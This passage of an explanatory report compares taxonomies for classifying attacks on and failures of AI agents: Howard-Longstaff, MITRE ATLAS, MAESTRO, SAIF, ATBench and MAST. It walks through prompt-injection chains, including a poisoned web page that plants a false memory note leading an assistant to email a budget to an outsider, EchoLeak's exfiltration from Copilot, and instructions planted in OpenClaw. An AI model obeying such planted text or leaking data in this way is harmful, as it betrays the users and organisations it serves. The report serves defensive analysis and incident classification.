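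| Action | Probe, scan, flood, authenticate, bypass, spoof, read, copy, steal, modify, delete | Modify | Copy |
| Target | Account, process, data, component, computer, network, internetwork | Data | Data |
| Unauthorised result | Increased access, disclosure of information, corruption of information, denial of service, theft of resources | Corruption | Disclosure |
| Objective | Challenge, status or thrill; political gain; financial gain; damage | Perhaps financial gain | The same |

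Some of the categories are dated. "Autonomous agent" meant a virus or a worm, not an office assistant. Others are more precise than everyday speech. Howard and Longstaff use "steal" only when the owner no longer has the thing, so the outsider in session 2 has not "stolen" the budget.

An action directed at a target is an *event*, whether or not it succeeds. An *attack* includes an event and consists of all five steps from tool to unauthorised result. An *incident* is a group of attacks linked by who carried them out, how, where, when or why. This partly answers the complaint that one attack fits several categories, since an incident can contain several attacks, each with its own row of answers.

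Howard and Longstaff also concluded from the order that defenders can try to break any of the connections between the seven steps, because an attacker needs a complete path through them. For example, defenders could patch the vulnerability or encrypt files so that a copy discloses nothing.

The scheme has two gaps for agents. It covers only intentional attacks, so it can't classify the honest project update with the budget attached. It also can't show how one attack made another possible. In the poisoned-page case, the result of the first attack is the tool of the second. Howard and Longstaff draw repeated attacks as a loop back to the start, which shows that a second attack happened but not how it used the result of the first.

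### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE, records the order of steps in real attacks. MITRE began it with Microsoft in 2020 and copied the structure of ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In both, a *tactic* is something an attacker wants to achieve at some point in an attack, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it.

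The May 2026 release of MITRE ATLAS has 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*. Fourteen of the tactics come from ATT&CK: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, defence evasion, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration, and impact. ATLAS adds AI model access, which covers how much of a model the attacker can reach, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as building a backdoor. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now publishes a release every month, so the totals have probably grown since May. Their project alone contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, many of them about agents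 and language models.

The tactics are columns in a table, ordered roughly from the beginning of an attack to its end. A real attack may skip columns or return to them, so each case study lists its techniques in the order they were used. In one, Microsoft testers attacked an internal model that assigned cloud computing resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, searched the copy for inputs it handled badly, and then used those inputs to make the original approve requests it should have refused. The labels "extraction" and "evasion" would both be correct, but only the order shows that the extraction made the evasion possible and that limiting queries might have prevented both.

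In February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four security findings about OpenClaw, an open-source agent. One finding resembles the fast version of the poisoned-page case. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious web page could get the agent to run a powerful tool without approval. That tool call then planted lasting instructions in the agent's future prompts, which let an attacker keep sending it commands. Because the tool call came before the instructions were planted, a defence that only inspected new memories would have acted too late to stop the first harmful action.

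### MAESTRO and the SAIF risk map

MAESTRO, a model that Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, starts from the architecture. It divides the systems around agents into seven layers:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others
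7. Agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and other software

MAESTRO first classifies threats by location, with a separate list for each layer. It then adds five cross-layer threats: supply chain attacks, lateral movement (using access to one layer to compromise another), privilege escalation, data leakage, and goal misalignment cascades, in which one agent's corrupted goal spreads to others. Analysts look for these after going through the layers one at a time.

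Huang gives an example with a clear order. An attacker breaks into the infrastructure at layer 4 and uses that access to put malicious data into the agent's store at layer 2, which corrupts the model at layer 1 when it is next updated. The names of the five threats are much less informative. "Data leakage" means that data from one layer gets out through another, but it doesn't specify which two. It is probably the closest cross-layer label for the poisoned-page case, but it describes only the last step. The false note would be classified as data tampering at layer 2 and the email as tool misuse at layer 7, with nothing to connect them.

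The Cloud Security Alliance's later article, *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, keeps the seven layers and praises the model, but says that few people use it. Most teams its author had worked with read about MAESTRO, agreed with it and went back to their old scanning tools.

Google's SAIF risk map uses *introduced* for the places where a risk can enter, *exposed* for where someone could notice or encounter it, and *mitigated* for where an organisation can act against it. Three of the map's 15 risks are directly relevant to the poisoned-page case.

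| Risk | Introduced | Exposed | Mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | In the model, which can confuse instructions with data | Input handling and the model, during use | Filters on inputs and outputs; training and evaluation |
| Rogue actions | When developers connect agents or plugins | During use, when output triggers an unintended action | Output handling; minimal permissions; human involvement |
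| Sensitive data disclosure | In several components, and partly in the nature of models | In the model, when it reveals the data | Output filters; testing; removing or labelling data before training |

Four of the other twelve risks concern data: poisoning it, training on it without permission, keeping or using it beyond permitted limits, and inferring sensitive facts from it. Five concern the model, which attackers can steal, reverse engineer, evade, or tamper with at its source or in deployment. The last three are denial of service, insecure output, and insecure components that developers connect to the system.

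On the map, "introduced" and "exposed" describe the history of a weakness, not the first two steps of an attack. Google counts prompt injection as inherent in AI models, so the risk is present before any attack. This history is useful to a developer, who can act long before an incident. It is less useful to an investigator, because the case involves all three risks in turn and the map has no arrows from one risk to the next.

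Google comes closer to describing a sequence in its extension for agents. It warns that malicious data in an agent's memory can lead to persistent attacks, and that an attacker can plant a trigger that stays inactive until the agent performs an unrelated task. In Google's example, a rule hidden in a calendar invitation makes the agent open the front door when the user later says a certain word. In September 2025 Google donated the framework's data to the Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry project that maintains a version called the CoSAI Risk Map.

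### The poisoned-page case as a graph

A directed graph can show the order of events, which the labels leave out. It consists of points joined by arrows, and here each arrow points from a contributing cause to its effect.

$$\text{page} \xrightarrow{1} \text{model, session 1} \xrightarrow{2} \text{stored note} \xrightarrow{3} \text{model, session 2} \xrightarrow{4} \text{email tool} \xrightarrow{5} \text{outsider}$$

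$$\text{budget file} \xrightarrow{6} \text{email tool}$$

The arrows follow much the same links as the fault-error-failure chain. They also include the file, because a false note can't make the assistant leak a budget it can't open.

| Arrow | What happens | Role | How a defence could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model reads the hidden text | Entry | Screen the page, or mark its text as untrusted |
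| 2 | The assistant saves the false note | Persistence | Ask the user to confirm any new preference |
| 3 | The note enters a prompt a week later | Persistence | Store each note's origin, and let untrusted notes expire |
| 4 | The model requests the extra email | Action | Compare the request with the user's task, or ask for approval |
| 5 | The message leaves the company | Impact | Block private attachments to unfamiliar addresses |
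| 6 | The tool attaches the budget | Action | Withhold files that the task doesn't require |

The defence at arrow 3 depends on information that some agents don't keep. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored user commands, text from web pages and output from third-party skills in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. Once the note is in such a memory, nothing distinguishes it from a real preference.

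Because the leak needs all six arrows, breaking any one of them prevents it. If $q_i$ is the chance that the defence at arrow $i$ fails, with $q_i = 1$ where there is no defence, and if the failures are independent, then an attack that would otherwise succeed gets through with probability

$$P(\text{leak}) = \prod_{i=1}^{6} q_i$$

If their failures were independent, three defences that each miss one attack in five would together miss one in 125. That figure is probably too optimistic if language models do the checking at arrows 1, 2 and 4, because wording that gets past one of them may well get past the others. A person who has to approve the email is more likely to fail for different reasons, such as being in a hurry.

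The graph also shows when a defence is no longer enough. Suppose that in session 1 the assistant also copied the hidden text into a shared project document, which it rereads in session 2. The graph then has a second path that bypasses the note, and a company that guards only its assistant's memory leaves that path open. Defences at arrows 1, 4, 5 and 6 would still work, since both paths include those arrows.

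In the fast version, the arrow from the first session's model goes straight to the email tool, and the note is on a side branch that leads nowhere. Comparing the two drawings shows that arrow 2 matters in only one of them.

### EchoLeak

Multi-step attacks of this kind have threatened widely used products. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. The group was demonstrating a possible attack rather than investigating a theft. Its own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), describes several chains of steps through which an attacker could extract data. Aim Labs called the flaw "zero-click" because the victim did not have to click on anything.

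The sequence began with an email from outside the company. Copilot read the email along with trusted material, and the email's contents influenced what Copilot did with internal data it was allowed to access. Some of that data could then leave the company. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the same path from untrusted email to privileged data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim Labs published the details in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

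Microsoft, Aim Labs and OWASP labeled this flaw differently. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft classified it as a critical information disclosure vulnerability, which describes its impact. Aim Labs called it an "LLM scope violation", meaning that outside input gets a model to access data beyond its intended context. OWASP's list for agents uses it as the example of goal hijacking. All three labels are reasonable, but they describe different points in the same sequence of events. A reader who knew that sequence could derive any of the labels, but the labels alone aren't enough to reconstruct it.

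### Sequences as classes

It is fair to object that a sequence only describes an event, while a taxonomy is supposed to group events. If every incident has its own graph, nothing has been grouped, and Howard and Longstaff's complaint that nobody can use long lists would apply even more strongly.

But the same sequence of events can recur in different products. Willison, in a commentary also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, recognised the flaw as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which malicious instructions reach a model, the model gathers private data, and the data leaves through a link. These attacks form a class defined by that sequence.

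To use such classes, investigators need a rule for when two sequences count as the same. One way is to replace each event with a broad role and compare the results:

| Case | Order of roles |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Entry, action, impact |
| Poisoned-page case | Entry, persistence, action, impact |
| Fast version | Entry, action, impact, persistence |
| HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw | Entry, action, persistence, further action |

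Four roles are enough to distinguish the two versions of the hotel page, which Baek and colleagues' labels could not do even when combined. Finer categories would distinguish more cases, but they soon produce too many classes. ATLAS's 16 tactics allow $16^5 = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible five-step sequences, but there were only 57 case studies in May 2026.

Analysts can also look for parts of sequences that incidents share, instead of whole sequences that match. MITRE combined its four OpenClaw cases into a single graph of attack paths and looked for techniques that kept appearing. The common ones were prompt injection, the use of the agent's own tools, and changes to its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls them chokepoints that attackers rely on. Four cases are limited evidence for that, particularly since researchers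 chose what to attack, but the method would also work on hundreds of cases. MITRE also develops a tool called Attack Flow, and says its fourth version helps defenders turn evidence from incidents into connected flows.

Unordered categories are still useful before anything has happened, when there is no sequence to record. Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The three conditions have no order, and a company can check for them on the day it installs an assistant.

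The sequence recorded after an incident can include only the events that were logged. If investigators had only the second session's log, they would record the poisoned-page case as "action, impact", the same sequence as an assistant's honest mistake.

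## Agreement between labellers and coverage of tests

Investigators who have the logs of both sessions may still disagree on how to classify the poisoned-page case. Repeatability was one of Howard and Longstaff's six criteria, but few groups that publish taxonomies of agent risk seem to have tested it. Some of the best evidence comes from the ATBench benchmark, which uses AgentDoG's three axes (source, failure mode and harm), and from studies of why groups of agents fail at ordinary tasks.

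### How ATBench got its labels

The first edition of ATBench, which *AgentDoG* describes, has 500 trajectories, half safe and half unsafe. Software wrote each trajectory to fit labels chosen in advance. Four language models (QwQ, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) then read every trajectory, voted on whether it was safe, and chose one label on each axis. The majority decided, and people settled the ties.

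All four models gave the same safe-or-unsafe verdict on 273 of the 500 trajectories. People checked a fifth of these and confirmed every verdict they checked. Two of ten expert annotators independently reviewed each of the other 227 trajectories, and a third decided when they disagreed.

The models' labels seem to have differed much more on categories than on safety. On the finished benchmark, GPT-5.2 matched 90.0% of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but only 41.6% of the sources, 20.4% of the failure modes and 30.8% of the harms. GPT-5.2 had cast one of the four votes on those labels, so one would expect it to match them fairly often. Presumably its vote was often in the minority, or the votes were so scattered that people had to decide.

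Li and colleagues describe the current edition, which has 1,000 trajectories, 497 of them unsafe. Two reviewers from a team of five read each trajectory along with its existing labels, and a third settled disagreements. The reviewers changed only five safe-or-unsafe labels. They made 165 corrections to the detailed labels, 64 to the source, 67 to the failure mode and 34 to the harm. About a quarter of the unsafe trajectories needed at least one of these corrections.

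Three graduate students who research agent safety also independently labelled 50 of the unsafe trajectories. On average, they matched the corrected labels in 84.7% of cases for source, 67.3% for failure mode and 84.7% for harm. Their individual scores for failure mode ranged from 60% to 72%.

The reviewers had changed about 13% of the failure-mode labels, but the students disagreed with about 33% of the corrected labels. The most likely explanation is that reviewers leave a defensible label in place even when they would have chosen a different one themselves. In the poisoned-page case, a reviewer who would have written "unconfirmed action" on a blank form might still accept "improper tool use". The corrected labels are therefore probably reasonable, but other labels would often be reasonable too.

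If a student's errors on the three axes were independent, all three labels would match the benchmark's only about 48% of the time ($0.847 \times 0.673 \times 0.847$). The students had the full definitions and a background in the subject, so a company's incident team would probably do worse.

### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement can make labellers look more consistent than they are. Suppose two investigators label a company's incidents "prompt injection" or "other", and each chooses "prompt injection" 90% of the time. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 82% of incidents ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

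Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two labellers, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two investigators agreed on 90% of incidents, their kappa would be only $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) \approx 0.44$. If they had used the two labels equally often, the same 90% would give a kappa of 0.80.

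Li and colleagues report percentages rather than kappa. If all the categories on an axis were equally common, chance agreement would be 1 in 8 for source, 1 in 14 for failure mode and 1 in 10 for harm, and the students' scores would correspond to kappas of roughly 0.82, 0.65 and 0.83. Failure mode would still have the lowest kappa, even though its larger number of categories makes chance agreement rarer. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to categories with similar meanings.

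This is awkward for anyone who repairs agents, since the failure mode is probably the label they need most.

### Models as labellers

Companies that run thousands of agents will want software to do the labelling. The latest scores for such software come from *AgentDoG2* (2026), which compares its new family of guard models with general-purpose models. The table combines these scores with Li and colleagues' results for people and an older model, all on the 1,000-trajectory edition.

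| Labeller | Safe or unsafe | Source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three graduate students, 50 cases | Not tested | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| AgentDoG2, 2 billion parameters | 80.3% | 59.8% | 21.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 78.0% | 38.0% | 14.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
| Random choice | 50.0% | 12.5% | 7.1% | 10.0% |

Scores from the two editions aren't comparable. GPT-5.2 judged safety correctly for 90.0% of the 500 trajectories in one edition but only 69.0% of the 1,000 in the other.

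The models are fairly good at detecting that something went wrong but much worse at classifying it. Failure modes are hard to classify partly because they are ambiguous, for people as well as models, but that can't explain a gap of more than 45 percentage points between the students and the best model in the table.

Some of the gap is probably due to unfamiliarity with the benchmark's conventions. Li and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 extra trajectories from the software that generated the benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 6.6% to 32.2% on source, from 3.0% to 12.3% on failure mode and from 8.2% to 31.5% on harm, which put it close to the far larger GPT-5.4. The small model probably learned where the boundaries between this taxonomy's categories lie, rather than becoming a better investigator than GPT-5.4 in general. A new member of an incident team has to learn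 the same boundaries.

The errors also follow a pattern. GPT-5.4 identified the source correctly in 73.8% of cases that began with a malicious user request, but almost never when a tool was secretly malicious. In one example, where the agent had chosen a malicious tool, four models recognised the trajectory as unsafe but none picked the right failure mode. They tended to choose broader categories such as "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". A company that used such a model to count its incidents would tend to overestimate the familiar categories and underestimate malicious tools. Collecting more incidents wouldn't help, because the same bias would affect all of them.

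*AgentDoG2* also introduces ATBench-Pro, a set of 1,000 trajectories that average 49 tool calls, compared with three in ATBench. On this benchmark GPT-6.1-Sol judged safety correctly in 62.7% of cases, and Llama Guard 3, a model built to moderate chat, did so in 59.9%. Llama Guard 3 detected practically none of the unsafe trajectories, and scored this high only because about 60% of the trajectories are safe. The published scores imply that GPT-6.1-Sol flagged about three quarters of all trajectories, including nearly all the unsafe ones. Its kappa would be about 0.32, compared with zero for Llama Guard 3.

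The revised taxonomy in *AgentDoG2* has 18 sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms. One of the new sources is contaminated memory, which fits the poisoned-page case. The case also fits indirect prompt injection, so annotators now have to choose between the two. An annotator who follows the rule of picking the earliest factor would choose the injection, unless the log starts with the second session.

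GPT-6.1-Sol's accuracy on failure mode rose from 14.1% on ATBench to 40.8% on ATBench-Pro, even though having more categories should make labelling harder. Better definitions may be part of the reason, because the revised failure modes refer only to observable behaviour, such as actions, tool calls and outputs, and not to an agent's presumed motives. But the trajectories changed too, and some categories may be more common than others in the new set, which would make guessing easier. Having the same people label trajectories under both sets of definitions would separate the effect of the definitions from that of the new trajectories.

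Some of the lowest scores may reflect missing labels rather than confusion between categories. Qwen3.8-27B judged safety correctly in 77.1% of ATBench-Pro cases but correctly named the source, failure mode and harm in only about 3%. Random choice would score higher, so the model presumably often gave no valid label, perhaps because it considered the trajectory safe.

### Failures in groups of agents

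The best-known agreement figure in this area concerns ordinary failures, with no attacker involved. Cemri and colleagues built MAST, a taxonomy of failures in systems where several agents work together. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they derived its 14 failure modes from 150 traces (records of agents' work) with the help of expert annotators, whose kappa was 0.88. They also released more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) summarises the three groups of failure modes:

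- **System design:** agents violate their task or role, or nobody has specified when they should stop.
- **Inter-agent misalignment:** coordination breaks down, for instance because one agent ignores what another told it.
- **Task verification:** agents check their results inadequately or incorrectly.

A kappa of 0.88 is high, and considerably better than the roughly 0.65 for ATBench's failure modes. But the labellers were experts who had helped build the taxonomy and had ample opportunity to learn what each category was supposed to mean.

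Experts don't always agree so well. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged separate aspects of failed collaborations between agents. One aspect was grounding, which is roughly whether the agents confirmed information with each other instead of assuming it. On grounding, their Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two labellers, was 0.398. Grounding may be hard to judge from a transcript, because an agent that repeats a number might be confirming it or just using it.

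*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines three failures in detail, two of which are clear instances of MAST categories. The third doesn't fit neatly. Agents that were trying to reach a consensus settled near a midpoint, but the closest MAST entry describes agents with different interpretations of the same thing. Committees of people also settle this way, so the failure isn't unusual, but three cases are too few to estimate how often it happens.

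A taxonomy built from a modest sample can easily miss unusual failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures this by drawing random samples from 3,211 failed trajectories and checking which categories of a taxonomy appear in them. The taxonomy has 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific failures.

| Trajectories sampled | Broad and narrower categories found | Specific failures found |
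|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 80.8% |
| 200 | All | 91.9% |
| 500 | All | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | All | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | All | All |

If MAST's failures follow a similar pattern, 150 traces would be plenty to cover its three groups but could miss a few rarer failure modes. The last row covers every failure that occurred in this dataset, but the dataset might not include a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. Rare failures matter more in security than in most fields, because an attacker who finds one can cause it on purpose.

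MAST allows several labels per conversation, so its percentages can add up to more than 100%. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses it to compare agents before and after training with a method called CoSIR. Conversations with coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and those with verification or termination failures fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. System-design failures hardly changed, going from 88.2% to 88.3%. The three figures for the untrained agents add up to about 215%, so the average conversation had failures in more than two groups. Because the system-design label applies to 88% of conversations, it does little to distinguish one from another.

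The researchers kept MAST's instructions and definitions but had GPT-5-mini assign the labels, so the experts' kappa of 0.88 doesn't apply to those labels. The comparison of results before and after training can still be fair if GPT-5-mini makes the same labelling mistakes in both, but confirming this would require checking a sample by hand.

Another approach is to identify which agent caused a failure, and at which step, instead of assigning the failure to a category. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, annotated with the responsible agent and the decisive error. The best of the three automated methods they tried identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random choice. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were not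 good enough for practical use either. Current models would probably do better, but perhaps not by much, since GPT-6.1-Sol scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on ATBench.

Finding the step is much harder than finding the agent, partly because there are more steps to choose from. In a log with 50 steps, a random guess would be right 2% of the time. Annotators also need a rule for deciding which error was decisive. In the poisoned-page case, the assistant could have prevented the leak by not saving the note or by not sending the extra email. An annotator who chose the email would be marked wrong if the answer key named the note.

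### Tested and untested threats

Researchers also use taxonomies to see which threats they have tested. The most careful attempt to do this for agents is Baek and colleagues' evidence map, based on their corpus of 66 studies.

| | Number | Single agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack studies | 22 | 16 | 6 |
| Benchmarks | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Only seven of the 22 studies test a defence. The attacks mostly target prompts, memory and tools. Areas with few tests include long-lasting compromises, failures of human oversight, and weaknesses in the governance and software supply chain that agents depend on. Testing is also limited within popular topics. For example, the broader taxonomy has three families of threats in which attackers poison, exploit or combine an agent's tools, but the studies that Baek and colleagues reviewed tested all three only on single agents.

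Baek and colleagues are right to warn that a gap in their selection may not reflect a gap in the field. For instance, the 11 benchmarks don't include *MemSecBench* or *MemoryDojo*. They also warn that a region covered by many studies may still be poorly tested, because those studies may share the same weak method.

The number of gaps on such a map depends heavily on how finely it divides the risks. Baek and colleagues' eight surfaces, seven boundaries and eight security properties give 448 combinations, before counting the ways agents can be organised. Twenty-two studies would leave most of these empty however well researchers planned them, and many of the combinations may not correspond to any realistic attack. Similarly, ATBench's 497 unsafe trajectories can cover at most 44% of the 1,120 combinations of source, failure mode and harm.

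A classification with too few categories can hide gaps in test coverage. The AiTM and MAMA studies would fill the same cell on a map that showed only the boundary between agents. Yet agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable to message tampering in AiTM but were generally among the arrangements that leaked less private information in MAMA. A company that relied on either result alone could choose the wrong arrangement for its purpose.

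Researchers also use the same word for different outcomes. Many benchmarks report an "attack success rate", but success may mean that a model wrote forbidden text, that an agent selected a malicious tool, or that something outside the agent actually changed. Baek and colleagues recommend separating three levels, which fit the poisoned-page case well:

| Level | Meaning | Poisoned-page case |
|---|---|---|
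| Model compromise | Malicious content changes the model's response | The model treats the page's hidden text as an instruction |
| Agent compromise | The attack changes the agent's goal, state, plan or choice of action | The assistant stores the false note |
| System impact | The attack causes a verifiable unauthorised, harmful or persistent change | The budget file reaches the outsider |

A test that ended after the first session could produce a 100% success rate without showing that any file would ever leak. It could also produce a 0% rate because the budget was still safe.

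Some tests follow an attack across sessions, even within the 11 benchmarks. AgentLAB, which has 644 attack cases, plants malicious memories in one phase and tests in a later one whether the agent retrieves and acts on them. Baek and colleagues recommend that researchers report how long an interaction lasted, what the agent retained, and whether the compromise survived the end of a session.

### Risks outside a guardrail's scope

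Some taxonomies leave out threats on purpose. The AI Security Lab at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, built a guardrail that inspects users' requests and agents' responses. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes the guardrail's taxonomy of 185 risk variants, with test cases for every variant in 133 languages. All four versions of the guardrail have an F1 score of at least 94% on these tests, a measure that penalises both missed threats and false alarms.

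A principle called "single-turn detectability" limits the taxonomy to risks visible in one request or response. It excludes risks that can be detected only over several turns, across a whole trajectory or by monitoring the wider system. This limit makes practical sense because the guardrail needs no memory, can return a verdict in about 50 milliseconds and is easy to add to many products. Its developers acknowledge the resulting gaps. The taxonomy covers 8 of the 17 threats in OWASP's guide to agentic threats and 6 of the 10 categories in its agentic top ten. The omissions include cascading failures and poisoned communication between agents.

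The tests therefore cover 100% of the guardrail's own taxonomy but less than half of OWASP's guide. A buyer who saw only the 100% figure and the scores above 94% could easily overestimate the protection.

The poisoned-page case would probably get past this guardrail. The user's two requests and the messages the user receives are all innocent. The response check looks for leaked information, but mainly for credentials and keys rather than details such as a budget.

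Adapting existing tests to the guardrail also changes what they measure. The developers took 158 cases from ATBench, extracted the text that carried the risk from each trajectory, and presented it as a single request. If they did this with the hotel page, the guardrail would receive only the hidden instructions and might well flag them. This wouldn't show whether it could detect a false note among an assistant's real memories a week later.

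### Counting one weakness twice

Overlapping categories can also distort a total. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, describe a method for attacking agents automatically and scoring the results in seven domains: governance, output quality, tool misuse, privacy, reliability and observability, agent behaviour, and access control. They define an agent's overall risk as a weighted sum:

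$$R(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i \, r_i$$

An agent's risk score in domain $i$ is $r_i$, between 0 and 1, and the weight of that domain is $w_i$. Kumar and colleagues tested a restaurant receptionist and a stock adviser, each with four different models, in 120 attack scenarios per domain. For each scenario, a language model went through a checklist of five to seven possible violations, and the score was the share that occurred. People then reviewed the high scores. The model and the human reviewers agreed strongly on high scores but less on borderline ones, so scores in the middle of the scale are the least reliable.

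The numbers in this example don't come from the paper. Suppose all seven domains have the same weight, $w_i = 1/7$, and testers find one weakness in the office assistant: it will email private files to strangers. They score the weakness 0.6.

| How testers count the weakness | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|
| Once, under tool misuse or under privacy | $0.6/7 \approx 0.086$ |
| Twice, under tool misuse and privacy | $2 \times 0.6/7 \approx 0.171$ |
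| Three times, under access control as well | $3 \times 0.6/7 \approx 0.257$ |

The definitions make double counting easy. Tool misuse includes unauthorised calls to other software, and privacy includes exposing personal data, so scenarios in both domains could trigger the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a strong correlation between the two scores would point to data theft. But a correlation can't show whether the testers found one weakness twice or two weaknesses that tend to occur in the same agents, particularly with only eight combinations of agent and model to compare.

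A weakness with two bad effects may deserve a higher severity score, but that is a poor reason to count by domain and accept the higher total, because the weight then depends on how the taxonomy's designers happened to draw the categories. If they split tool misuse into "wrong tool" and "wrong parameters" and kept equal weights, tools would account for two domains out of eight instead of one out of seven. The share of the total that depends on tools would rise from 14% to 25% without any change in the agent.

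Testers can avoid the problem by giving each weakness an identifier and counting weaknesses instead of domains. The emailed files would then count once, however many labels they had. Baek and colleagues' labels would work for this, as long as testers don't add up the labels themselves.
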